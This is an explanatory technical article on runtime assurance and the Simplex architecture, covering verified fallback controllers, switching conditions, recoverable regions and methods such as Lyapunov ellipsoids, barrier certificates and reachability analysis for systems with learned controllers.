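# Runtime assurance and Simplex architectures with verified fallback controllers

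## The basic idea: an unverified controller, a verified backup and a rule for switching

Runtime assurance (RTA) is a method for running a physical system under a controller that nobody has proved safe. A monitor checks each of the controller's commands as the system runs, and changes or replaces any that would endanger the system. The original form, the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, hands control entirely to a simple backup controller when the system nears an unsafe state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial, lists applications in road vehicles, walking robots, manipulator arms, aircraft and spacecraft. The method has drawn new interest because some controllers are now neural networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex architecture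 as the last layer of protection in vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models.

### Plant, state, controller

Control engineers call the thing under control the plant. Its state is the list of numbers needed to predict what it will do next under given commands. For a car driving straight at a wall, the state is the distance d to the wall and the speed v. A controller is a rule that turns the state into a command for the actuators, such as brakes, motors or rudders. Actuators have limits, and this car can brake at most at b = 5 m/s².

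A digital controller works in rounds. In each round it reads the sensors, computes a command and holds that command until the next round. The fixed interval between commands is the control period. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, gives 10 to 100 rounds per second as typical, which is a control period of 0.01 to 0.1 seconds. If x is the state and u is the command, a model F of the plant predicts the state one period later as x⁺ = F(x, u).

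### Why testing cannot settle the matter

A learned controller is typically a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure has set from examples or by trial and error. No designer can explain why a particular number has its value. *FAA's ROADMAP for the unknowable AI future*, by JDA Solutions, quotes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, as saying that systems that learn their abilities pose a new problem because they lack the principles behind traditional engineering design. The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. When the safety target is strict enough, testing cannot verify even the fixed kind.

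Commercial aviation has a very strict safety standard. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues, following a 1988 FAA circular, define as a probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) has since replaced that circular and also sets separate safety objectives for catastrophic failures. European guidance, as restated by the training firm Sassofia (2024), describes such failures as ones that nobody expects in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of a type.

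Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would have to run to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours, so the first failure would take on average about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A target of one failure per billion hours is ten times less strict, but the wait would still be about 114,000 years with one copy and 11 years with 10,000. A sound estimate would also need far more than one observed failure. These figures are for tests under real operating conditions. Simulator hours cost less, but they are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulator matches those conditions.

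Repairing each fault and testing again does not make the method work. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.08% after the sixth. A flight controller that receives ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. They extended the trend to that rate and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which would alone take about 340,000 years to appear. The problem is, if anything, worse for a neural network, because retraining can change its behavior everywhere at once, and test hours on the old version then provide little evidence about the new one.

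Running several identical controllers and taking a vote does not protect against design faults, because every copy shares them. Such shared faults are common in learned components, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). Separately written versions would help if they failed independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify that assumption at such low failure rates. Another approach is to prove mathematically that the network itself behaves correctly. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge notable efforts to do this, but add that the complexity of these controllers often rules out a rigorous guarantee.

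### The three components

Runtime assurance leaves the network unproved and relies on proofs about other parts of the system. The primary controller drives the route or flies the mission, and it may be as complicated as its designers like. The backup controller only has to keep the system safe once it takes over. For the car, that can be as simple as braking to a standstill. Because this task is so narrow, engineers may be able to verify the backup, which means showing that it meets its stated requirements. Every control period, the decision module applies the switching condition, a test of whether the backup must take over, and passes one of the two controllers' commands to the actuators. Engineers have to verify this module as well.

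The design keeps the primary controller because a safe backup may not be able to do the system's job. A backup that only brakes, for example, can keep a car safe but can't drive it to a destination. Where a simple controller can do the whole job, Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance because the additional parts cost money, can themselves fail and give an attacker more targets.

The primary controller may also be a person. In fighter aircraft with automatic ground collision avoidance, the pilot flies and the backup is a programmed maneuver that rolls the wings level and pulls up. The monitor needs data on the aircraft's position and trajectory, but not on whether a person or a program moved the stick. The pattern does not require a single control loop either. In *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations work, a rules engine is the decision module between learned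 software agents and conventional algorithms that engineers have validated.

Researchers have reinvented the design many times, so the names vary.

| Component | Other names |
|---|---|
| Primary controller | advanced, complex, nominal, high-performance or unverified controller; doer |
| Backup controller | safety, recovery, reversionary, verified or high-assurance controller |
| Decision module | monitor, watchdog, decision logic, switch; gate; checker |

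The term "baseline controller" is ambiguous. Hobbs and colleagues list it among the names for the primary controller, while *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) uses it for the verified backup, which is the more common use in work on Simplex. Two names for the backup also differ in meaning. A recovery controller gets the system out of an emergency and returns control as soon as it can, while a reversionary controller takes over the rest of the job but does it less well than the primary.

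### What counts as safe

The switching condition must detect danger before the system leaves the constraint set, which contains all states that break no safety rule at that moment. For the car, the only rule is not to run into the wall, so the constraint set is d ≥ 0, at any speed.

Now let the car travel at 18 m/s, about 65 km/h. Full braking brings it to rest in v/b = 3.6 seconds, at an average speed of v/2, and so it covers

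v²/(2b) = 18²/(2 × 5) = 32.4 m.

A car 30 m from the wall at this speed is still inside the constraint set, but it can no longer avoid a crash. Even if it brakes fully from that instant, it hits the wall at about 4.9 m/s. The constraint set therefore contains states from which a crash is certain, and a monitor that waited for the car to leave the set would detect the crash too late to prevent it.

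The monitor needs a set of states that the system cannot leave. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if the system, once inside, stays inside for as long as that controller is in charge. For example, the set of all states with d ≥ v²/(2b) is forward invariant under full braking, because the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. It is not forward invariant under a controller that holds the speed constant, because the distance to the wall shrinks while the stopping distance stays the same. Forward invariance therefore depends on both the plant and the controller, so we can't say whether a region is safe without specifying which controller is in charge there.

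Some regions are not invariant under any controller. The car's constraint set is one of them, because it includes states such as 30 m from the wall at 18 m/s, where even full braking cannot stop the car in time. The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some permitted sequence of commands keeps the system within its constraints forever. For this car, the kernel is the set d ≥ v²/(2b), because full braking stops the car soonest. (A car that is stationary or moving away from the wall is safe at any distance.) The kernel depends on the plant and its actuator limits, so software cannot enlarge it.

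The recoverable region is narrower in principle. It contains the states from which engineers have proved that the chosen backup controller keeps the system inside the constraint set for ever. In symbols, if φ(t; x) is the state that the system reaches t seconds after the backup takes over in state x, and C is the constraint set, then every x in the recoverable region satisfies

φ(t; x) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0.

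If the backup brakes at the full 5 m/s², the recoverable region can be as large as the viability kernel. But if the designers choose a backup that brakes at 2.5 m/s² for passenger comfort, it needs 64.8 m to stop from 18 m/s. A car travelling at that speed 50 m from the wall is then inside the viability kernel, because hard braking would stop it in time, but outside the recoverable region, because this backup would not. The decision module has to hand over control no later than 64.8 m from the wall for the backup to prevent a collision. The region can also be smaller because the proof is weak. Hobbs and colleagues give an example in which their mathematical certificate covers only part of the area where the backup succeeds. So the recoverable region always lies within the viability kernel, which lies within the constraint set.

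### One control period, step by step

Suppose the car has the hard-braking backup and a control period of 0.1 s. It is 35 m from the wall and travelling at 18 m/s. Its primary controller, a neural network that has not recognized the wall, commands it to hold that speed.

Both controllers compute a command from the state measured by the sensors. Before any command reaches the actuators, the decision module uses the model of the car to predict where the primary controller's command would lead. Hobbs and colleagues call this a probe step. After one period at constant speed, the car would be 33.2 m from the wall. This is more than 32.4 m, so the predicted state is in the recoverable region and the decision module lets the command through.

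A tenth of a second later the car is at 33.2 m and the network again outputs a command to hold the speed. This time the predicted distance is 31.4 m, which is too close, so the module discards the command and applies the brakes. One period later the car is about 31.4 m from the wall, but its speed has fallen to 17.5 m/s, from which it can stop in 30.6 m. If the backup stays in control, the car stops 0.8 m from the wall.

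The module tests the next state, so it intervenes while the car can still be saved. A module that tested only the present state would have accepted 33.2 m, passed the command on, and detected the problem one period later, too late to correct it. The module also has to finish its computation well within the control period. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports computation times for a Simplex design for mobile robots of 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, under a tenth of the control period.

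Simplex replaces the whole command, as in this example. A safety filter, the other main form of runtime assurance, changes the command only as much as safety requires.

### The promise

The safety argument for such a system is by induction. The car starts in the recoverable region. In each period, the module passes the primary controller's command only if that command would keep the car in the region. Otherwise, the module applies the backup, which keeps the car in the region because the region is forward invariant under the backup. The car therefore stays in the region, where no state violates a rule.

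This argument does not depend on how the primary controller arrives at its commands, so it holds whether the network is trained well or badly. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers need not repeat the verification when the primary controller changes, and that the verification does not get harder as that controller grows more complex. They still want some confidence in the primary controller, and offer runtime assurance as an addition to it.

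If the model is correct, the sensors are reliable and a few further assumptions hold, developers can argue safety once, for the monitor and the backup, and then retrain or replace the primary controller without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this separation. The safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe, applies to the gate that commands pass through. This is the main attraction for learned controllers, because new versions appear faster than anyone could recertify the whole system.

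## The origins of Simplex: upgrading control software while the plant runs

Simplex began as a way to replace ordinary control software without stopping the plant. Its designers worked at the Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a factory whose research department had found a way to improve product yield and quality. A pilot plant confirmed the gain, and the software change was small. But the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager opposed the change, and the factory never adopted it. They also describe a factory that bought a better machine from a new vendor, could test it safely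 only during downtime, and spent several times the machine's price on connecting it to the rest of the line.

Defense systems had the same problem, and standard commercial parts added a new form of it. Vendors decide when to release new versions, and some of those versions contain bugs. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1996) call this the vendor-driven upgrade problem in *Evolving dependable real-time systems*. They wanted operators to be able to install a new controller on a running plant and lose nothing if it turned out to be faulty.

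### The upgrade paradox

The standard protection for critical systems was to run copies of one program on several computers and use the majority output. This works when a computer breaks, but it makes upgrades harder. If engineers install a better controller on one of three voting computers, the two old copies outvote it whenever its output differs, so the plant runs exactly as before. If they install it on two, the new version wins every vote, even when a bug produced its output. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

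The cause is that the vote compares outputs. A better controller has to produce different outputs from the old one, and a majority vote treats every difference as a fault. Sha and colleagues therefore looked for another test of correctness, and distinguished three kinds of redundancy:

- Replication runs identical copies.
- Functional redundancy uses different programs that give the same output for the same input, such as two methods of solving one set of equations.
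- Analytic redundancy allows the outputs to differ, provided that both programs meet the same requirements.

An airliner's oxygen mask, for example, is analytically redundant to its pressurized cabin. The two work differently and the cabin is much more comfortable, but both keep the passengers alive.

To apply this idea to controllers, engineers have to write the requirements in a form that a computer can check. The 1995 design does this with a "consistency model", a set of constraints on the controller's inputs and outputs and on the state of the plant. The method later suited neural networks, which the 1995 report does not discuss, because the model contains nothing about the controller's internal workings.

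### Judging a controller by the state of the plant

The consistency model divides the plant's states into three classes. Operational states are those the plant must pass through to do its job. Mishap states involve damage or injury. All other states are hazardous. The safety margin is the shortest distance between an operational state and a mishap state, such as the distance to the edge of a cliff. When states are discrete, the margin is the number of hazardous steps before a mishap. A child-proof medicine bottle has one such step, because the user must push the cap down before it will turn.

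A switching condition needs the recoverable region, which Sha's later work supplied, because this margin doesn't show whether the fallback controller can still recover the plant.

Sha and colleagues replaced majority voting on outputs with what they call model-based voting. One of three computers, the leader, controls the plant while the other two check whether it violates the consistency model. If both find a violation, they remove the leader and one of them takes over. Engineers can therefore install a new controller on a single computer and make that computer the leader. This resolves the paradox because the plant benefits from the upgrade while two computers with the old software stand by. Sha and colleagues state that the group removes a faulty leader within two sampling periods of the violation becoming detectable, counting the longest period in the group. If that period is 0.1 s, removal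 takes up to 0.2 s, during which a car at 18 m/s travels 3.6 m, and the safety margin has to allow for this distance.

A faulty controller can also do harm by taking too long. On a single computer, the old and new controllers share a processor, and a new controller stuck in a loop could use up the time the backup needs. Simplex relies here on rate-monotonic scheduling, which gives higher priority to tasks that run more often. Independent tasks all meet their deadlines if their combined share of the processor's time stays below a limit, which is about 83% for two tasks and falls toward 69% as the number of tasks grows. Suppose that in every 20 ms the backup needs 2 ms and the new controller needs 10 ms. Together they use 60% of the processor's time, so both finish on time.

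The calculation fails if a bug makes the new controller run longer than its designers declared. Sha and colleagues offer two remedies. The operating system can count the processor time each controller uses and compare it with the expected figure, or the backup can have priority over every controller on trial. The design also keeps software modules in separate areas of memory. Controllers on trial communicate with the outside only through the backup's unit, which can cut them off.

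The upgrade takes four steps. The system first creates the new controller alongside the old one. The new controller then receives live data and computes commands, which the system monitors but does not use. The system waits until those commands have settled, because a controller that starts without knowledge of the plant's recent state may jolt the plant. Finally, it switches the new controller on and the old one off.

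### Demonstrations

The first demonstrations used an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller has to balance upright. The rod falls within moments if the controller fails. In Sha and colleagues' single-computer version, members of the audience rewrote the control software while it ran and inserted any bugs they liked. In a three-computer version, the design also withstood malicious commands from someone with full administrator rights on one machine. Sha and colleagues report that performance could improve but not degrade. They don't say how many trials they ran, and a pendulum is an easy case because its physics is well known and a fall does no harm.

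In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied Simplex to plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition, a standard step in semiconductor manufacturing that lays thin films on wafers. The main aim in an industrial process like this is to avoid lost production.

Work then turned to military aircraft. *INSERT* (Calloni, DelPrincipe and colleagues, 1999) describes an effort at Lockheed Martin to bring the technology into the avionics of major weapon systems. The team started with a reliable baseline algorithm and wrapped it in the architecture before adding anything new.

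### Sha's case for a simple core

By 1998 Sha had moved to the University of Illinois. In *Using simplicity to control complexity*, Sha (2001) considered the more general question of whether diversity in software makes a system more robust. One school held that it does and favored N-version programming, in which teams write the same program independently and the system takes a majority vote, hoping that the teams will make different mistakes. The opposing school wanted to spend all the effort on getting one version right.

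Sha's argument starts from three postulates, which University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on his slides, sets out. Complexity breeds bugs. The obvious bugs are quick to fix, but the last few are very hard to find. And budgets are finite, so three teams have to share the effort that one team would otherwise have had. A simple formula fits the first two postulates. If a program has complexity C and its developers spend effort E on it, the probability that it runs for a time t without failure is

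R = e^(−kCt/E),

where k is a constant. Twice the complexity doubles the failure rate, and twice the effort halves it. A program that gets a third of the effort therefore fails three times as often.

*Well-formed Dependency and Open-loop Safety* (2017), a companion lecture from the University of Illinois, works through an example of a program with a mean time to failure of ten years. The simple backup has a tenth of the main program's complexity. The table gives the probability that each design survives. Some entries come from the lecture, and the rest follow from the same formula.

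| Design | After 1 year | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 90.5% | 22.3% |
| Three versions with a vote, each with the full effort | 97.5% | 12.7% |
| Three versions with a vote, sharing the effort | 83.3% | 0.04% |
| Three versions tried in turn, sharing the effort | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| One version with a simple backup, each with the full effort | 99.9% | 89.2% |
| One version with a simple backup, sharing the effort equally | 99.6% | 75.4% |

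The fourth row is recovery blocks, in which the system runs one version, applies an acceptance test to the result, and tries the next version if the test fails. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's paper, notes that the comparison assumes a perfect acceptance test for recovery blocks and independent faults for N-version programming, and that Sha considered neither easy to achieve in practice.

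The simple backup does far better over 15 years because it only has to meet the critical requirements. Sha's example is sorting a list. Quicksort is fast but easy to get wrong, while bubble sort is slow but easy to verify. A programmer can run quicksort first and pass its result to bubble sort, which finishes in one quick pass if the list is already in order and corrects it if not, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

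This works only if the unreliable part can't damage the reliable one. Quicksort might run forever. It might also lose an item, and bubble sort would then sort the wrong list. The University of Illinois lecture therefore adds a time limit and lets quicksort rearrange a protected list without changing its contents. Its rule for designers is "Use but do not depend on less reliable components."

For physical systems, Sha proposed forward recovery, in which the backup steers the plant to safety from wherever the faulty controller has left it. This is necessary because physical motion can't be undone the way a failed calculation sometimes can. According to Foo, Sha found a systematic way to design such recovery for plants that are well described by linear or piecewise linear equations. The switch acts at the edge of a recoverable region, an ellipsoid inside the constraint set, so it no longer depends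 on the 1995 safety margin. Foo's slides also mention the Boeing 777, whose flight control software pairs a sophisticated new controller with an older one based on the 747's.

### Testing the argument

The formula is one convenient choice among many that satisfy the postulates, and the lectures include no fit to data from real projects. It also assumes that the three versions share no work. In practice the teams could share a specification and a test rig, so each version would benefit from more than a third of the total effort.

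The case against N-version programming depends on how reliable the software already is. Foo's slides conclude that a single version is better "nearly all the time", which is true in the table, but the formula gives the opposite result for short missions. Over one month, a single version has a 0.83% chance of failing, while three versions that share the same budget have a 0.18% chance. The two designs break even at a reliability of about 95.6%, and above that level three versions are more reliable. Every safety-critical system has to be far above that level, so a finite budget is not a good reason to reject N-version programming for such systems.

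The better reason is that the 0.18% figure assumes the faults are independent, and they are not. The embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle describes a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program from the same requirements. Each version went through a million tests, and many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem they had studied. The result supports Butler and Finelli's doubts about that assumption.

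The same formula also makes Simplex look too good, because the lecture gives the backup its own full budget, which breaks the third postulate. Counting the backup against a shared budget lowers the 15-year figure from 89.2% to 75.4%, still more than three times that of the single version. A team that spent its whole budget on the simple program and built no primary controller would reach 86.1%. In this model, then, nearly all the safety over long periods comes from the backup, and the primary controller is there for its performance.

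The lecture also assumes that the switch never fails. If the switch is as complex as the backup and gets as much effort, 89.2% falls to 76.8%. The calculation also treats failures of the primary and the backup as independent, an assumption that Sha's supporters criticize in N-version programming. The assumption is more plausible for Simplex, because the two controllers do different jobs and engineers can verify the simpler one. But a wrong sensor reading or an error in the shared model of the plant can still make both fail.

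Simplex depends on the backup being simple. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* distinguishes the complexity of a program from the complexity of the problem it solves, and disputes the common view that dividing a program into modules reduces complexity. A tenfold reduction in complexity is plausible only where staying safe is much easier than doing the job, as when a car can simply brake on an empty road. On a busy motorway, a sudden stop can cause a crash, so a safe backup has to account for the traffic.

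### From software upgrades to learned controllers

Foo lists neural networks among the hard-to-verify techniques that Sha's 2001 paper allowed in the high-performance half of the system. By 2008, upgrades were just one of several uses for Simplex. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, described it as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

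When Simplex is used for an upgrade, operators can relax the monitoring once the new controller has been shown to be reliable, which the 1995 design explicitly allowed for. A learned controller may never be shown to be reliable enough, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave, and retraining would mean evaluating it again. The monitoring and the fallback controller therefore have to stay in place permanently.

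The backup changed even more. A factory that upgrades its software already has a backup in the old controller, which does the whole job and has run for years. A new kind of robot or aircraft with a learned controller often has no predecessor, so its engineers have to design a backup from scratch and prove which states it can recover from.

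## Switching conditions computed before deployment

The decision module has only a fraction of a control period to evaluate each command. Engineers can calculate the recoverable region at design time, so that the module only has to check whether a state lies inside it. The switching condition also has to allow for how far the primary controller could move the plant before the next check.

### The proof by induction

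Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, let the primary controller act for one more period only if two conditions hold:

- No state that the plant can pass through during the period breaks a safety rule.
- Every state that the plant can be in at the end of the period lies in the recoverable region.

These conditions extend the earlier induction argument to the time between consecutive checks. If both hold, the plant satisfies every constraint throughout the period and ends it in the region. If either fails, the backup controller takes over from the current state, which is still in the region.

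The condition on intermediate states matters because a digital controller samples the plant only at intervals. A drone at 20 m/s moves 2 m in 0.1 s, so the model could predict a safe position in front of a thin wall at one sample and a safe position behind it at the next. For the car, the condition on the final state is enough because there is no safe state beyond the wall.

### The margin for one period

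The car's hard-braking backup needs v²/(2b) to stop, or 32.4 m from 18 m/s. Suppose the primary controller can accelerate at up to a = 3 m/s² and the control period is T = 0.1 s. In the worst case the car accelerates fully for the whole period. It covers vT + ½aT², which is 1.8 m, and its speed rises to v + aT, or 18.3 m/s. It then needs 33.5 m to stop. The primary controller may therefore act only if

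d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b),

which comes to 35.3 m. The margin for one period is 2.9 m, of which 1.8 m is distance travelled and 1.1 m is the longer stop from a higher speed. Halving the control period would halve the margin.

This worst-case rule holds for any command, so the module doesn't need to read the primary controller's command. A module that does read it can wait longer before braking. If the command is to hold the speed, 34.2 m from the wall is enough. The earlier example used that version, so the car continued at 35 m, where the worst-case rule would already have applied the brakes.

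For the car, the stopping-distance formula gives the recoverable region directly. Most plants have no such formula, so engineers have to find a region by other means. They rarely find the whole recoverable region, and every state they miss makes the module intervene sooner than necessary.

### Lyapunov ellipsoids

The oldest method applies to linear plants with a linear backup, where the state x changes at the rate Ax for a fixed matrix A. Engineers look for a Lyapunov function V(x), an energy-like measure that is zero at the state where the plant should settle, positive everywhere else, and decreasing while the backup is in control. If the backup takes over when V ≤ c, V never rises above c. If every state with V ≤ c is also inside the constraint set, those states belong to the recoverable region.

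The usual choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. The states with V ≤ c fill an ellipse, or an ellipsoid with more than two state variables. V falls whenever AᵀP + PA is negative definite, meaning xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x is negative for every nonzero x.

Hobbs and colleagues give a small example that works for a cart on a track. Its position x₁ and speed x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1, so the constraint set is a square. The backup commands an acceleration of −x₁ − x₂, which acts like a spring and a damper. Writing each matrix row by row, with a semicolon between rows,

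A = (0, 1; −1, −1) and P = (1.2, 0.1; 0.1, 1.1).

Multiplying out gives AᵀP + PA = (−0.2, 0; 0, −2), so V changes at the rate −0.2x₁² − 2x₂² and always falls. The ellipse V ≤ 1 fits inside the square and covers about 69% of it.

Linear matrix inequalities can express both requirements, that V falls and that the ellipse fits inside the constraints. Standard software solves these inequalities efficiently and returns the largest ellipse that satisfies them. For the cart this is the circle x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, which covers 79% of the square. Actuator limits add further inequalities. Inside the circle the backup commands accelerations of up to 1.41, and if the actuator can deliver only 1, the largest ellipse covers 68% of the square.

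With a strong enough actuator, the backup keeps the cart inside the square from about 94% of the starting states. The ellipse misses many of these states because the true region has flat sides and two sharp corners. A better solver would not fix this, because the error comes from the choice of shape. The method also requires engineers to replace a nonlinear plant with a linear approximation. If a parameter such as load or road curvature varies, a single ellipse has to work for all the parameter's values, and the worst value determines the ellipse's size.

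To base the switch on an ellipse, engineers define h(x) = c − V(x), which is zero on the edge and positive inside. The backup takes over when h falls to a chosen margin. (Hobbs and colleagues print the inequality for this condition backwards, but their explanation makes the intended direction clear.) If the module checks the state only once per period, the margin must be at least as large as the most h can fall in one period.

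### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function h that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot go from positive to negative while the backup controller acts. The plant does not have to settle at one point. The set of states where h is positive therefore lies within the recoverable region, and it can have any shape. For the car, h = d − v²/(2b) is a barrier certificate because it stays constant under full braking.

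For harder plants, a program can search for a polynomial h whose coefficients turn each condition on the certificate into a sum of squares, which is never negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is positive for every x. The program's solver works with rounded numbers and can return a wrong answer, so Yang and colleagues check its result with Z3, a logic solver that searches for any state where a condition fails.

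Yang and colleagues tried this on a water tank whose level must stay between 0 and 11. The backup fills and drains the tank in turn, so the level never settles and a Lyapunov function of the usual kind would not exist. The resulting region runs from 0.04 to 10.97, nearly the whole safe range. The search took 1.1 seconds and the check 0.2 seconds. The second test was a car that must stop at a sign 11.3 units ahead. The solver succeeded only after they moved the sign 1.3 units closer in the calculation, which leaves more than a tenth of the distance unused.

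Both examples are small, with one and two continuous variables. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial system with ten as evidence that the search can handle larger systems. The search works only for plants whose equations are polynomials or can be rewritten as polynomials, and even in these two examples Yang and colleagues had to adjust the model to suit the software.

Yang and colleagues' method still calculates the reachable states for the next period at runtime. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) replaces that calculation with a formula. The formula uses a Taylor expansion to predict h one period ahead from its present value and rates of change, then subtracts a precomputed bound on the prediction error. The backup takes over if the result is zero or less, or if any variable could leave the range for which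 the error bound is valid.

When the car is moving at 18 m/s with full acceleration, h falls at v(1 + a/b) = 28.8 m/s. The predicted fall over 0.1 s is 2.88 m, with an error of at most 0.024 m. The primary controller may therefore act only while h exceeds 2.9 m, so the car has to be at least 35.3 m from the wall, as before.

The proof has a small gap. It uses the value of h predicted for the end of the period as a lower bound for the whole period, which is wrong if h dips and recovers in between. The dip would be tiny with short periods, and bounding h throughout the period would close the gap.

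Damare and colleagues tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a local electricity network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The primary voltage controller was a neural network, and the backup was a conventional controller. The certificates were polynomials with 41 to 92 terms, which a processor can evaluate well within the control period of 3.2 ms. To measure how early the module switched, they used a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched at 0.4921 kV on average, about three control periods (9 ms) before the voltage would have exceeded the limit of 0.4944 kV.

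They also searched 100,000 starting states for small input disturbances that would make the network fail. They found 19 across three versions of the microgrid, and the backup prevented a violation in every case. The formula assumes an exact model, but theirs was approximate. In the version they used for the switching test, the model's voltage differed from the more detailed simulator's by at most 0.08%, well below the 0.46% gap between the switching point and the limit.

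### Backward reachability

Engineers can also work backward from the unsafe states. They start with the set of all unsafe states, add every state from which the plant, under the backup controller, would enter the set within one period, and repeat until the set stops growing. The states outside the set are recoverable. Engineers then step back one more period, this time allowing any command the primary controller might give, to find the states where the module has to switch.

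For the car at 18 m/s, calculating back one second from the wall shows that the car will crash within that second, even under full braking, if it is less than 15.5 m away. Calculating back two seconds raises this distance to 26 m. The distance reaches 32.4 m at 3.6 seconds and then stops growing, because full braking brings the car to rest in that time. Allowing for one more period of full acceleration before braking raises it to 35.3 m.

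*Sandboxing Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2011 paper by Bak and colleagues, uses reachability analysis to build the decision module. According to Yang and colleagues, the analysis is done entirely offline and needs only limits on how fast the state can change. The approach handles nonlinear plants, plants that switch between modes, and regions of any shape.

The difficulty is the amount of computation. A grid with 100 steps per variable has 10,000 cells for a plant with two variables and a trillion for one with six. The calculation also has to enclose each set of states in a simple shape such as a box, which includes states the plant can't reach. The next step carries those states forward too, so the error grows. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. It errs on the safe side, because it makes the dangerous set too large and the recoverable region too small. But Yang and colleagues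 report that over an unlimited time the error often keeps the calculation from converging, and that useful results take a lot of expert tuning.

A barrier certificate therefore covers all future time under the backup controller, and reachability analysis covers only the single period under the primary controller, where the error has little time to grow.

### Regions for the present situation

All these methods normally produce one fixed region, which must be valid in every situation the plant may meet. Jäger and colleagues instead calculate many regions in advance and combine the relevant ones at run time. Their example is a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of the path it follows. The state is the robot's distance from the path and its heading error. The situation is the curvature of the path, which ranges from a tight left bend to a tight right bend. The backup is a standard path-following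 rule that steers toward a point some way ahead and slows down in bends.

The offline work starts with contraction analysis, which shows that any two nearby trajectories draw closer together. For a linear plant, this reduces to the Lyapunov condition on AᵀP + PA. For a nonlinear plant, the computer has to check a similar condition on the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the plant's rate of change depends on its state. It checks box by box, splitting any box that fails. The result is a small ellipse in which the backup is stable for every curvature in the range. The next step uses this ellipse as a target.

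That step divides the curvature range into narrow bins and the states into cells. For each cell and bin, it calculates all trajectories of the robot under the backup for up to 3.5 seconds. It accepts the cell if every trajectory stays within 1 m of the path and at some moment they are all inside the target ellipse. Otherwise it splits the cell and tries again, up to a fixed depth. To limit the wrapping effect, it describes each set of states by a Taylor model, a curved shape given by a polynomial plus a small interval for the error. The result is one region per bin, along with the longest time any recovery takes. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for one setting of the backup, with only two state variables and one parameter.

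At run time, the module estimates which curvatures the robot will encounter during a recovery and keeps only the states that lie in the regions for all the corresponding curvature bins. A gentle stretch of path involves few bins, so the resulting region is larger than one that also had to cover the sharpest bends.

It is less clear whether this is safe when the curvature changes during a recovery, because each region comes from trajectories that stay within one bin. A state may be recoverable in both a steady left bend and a steady right bend, yet the first half of a left-bend recovery could take the robot to a state from which the right-bend recovery fails. Jäger and colleagues state that keeping only the shared states covers such changes, but their argument does not rule out this case. This failure did not occur in their simulations, in which the curvature changed every few meters.

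The design also uses two backup controllers, which Jäger and colleagues chose after trying 24 settings. One has a target speed of 1 m/s and a larger region, and the other has a target speed of 1.5 m/s and recovers faster. The primary controller may act as long as at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. Otherwise, the last backup that qualified takes over. If that is the 1 m/s backup, it can pass control to the 1.5 m/s backup as soon as the robot enters that backup's region. The switch is latched, so the primary controller regains control only when the robot is well inside the target ellipse.

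In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, Jäger and colleagues reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds per run. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path in 4,000 runs, so looking one period ahead was enough. With both backups available, the module switched at an average of 0.439 m from the path, compared with 0.392 m with only the faster backup, so the primary controller could stray about 12% farther before the switch.

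Predicting one period ahead failed on the real robot because the equations leave out wheel slip and the motors' response time. Jäger and colleagues then made the module predict further ahead, assuming that the primary controller's command stays constant. The table shows the largest distance from the path on circular tracks of three curvatures, with a limit of 1 m.

| Prediction | Slower backup | Faster backup | Both |
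|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one period) | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

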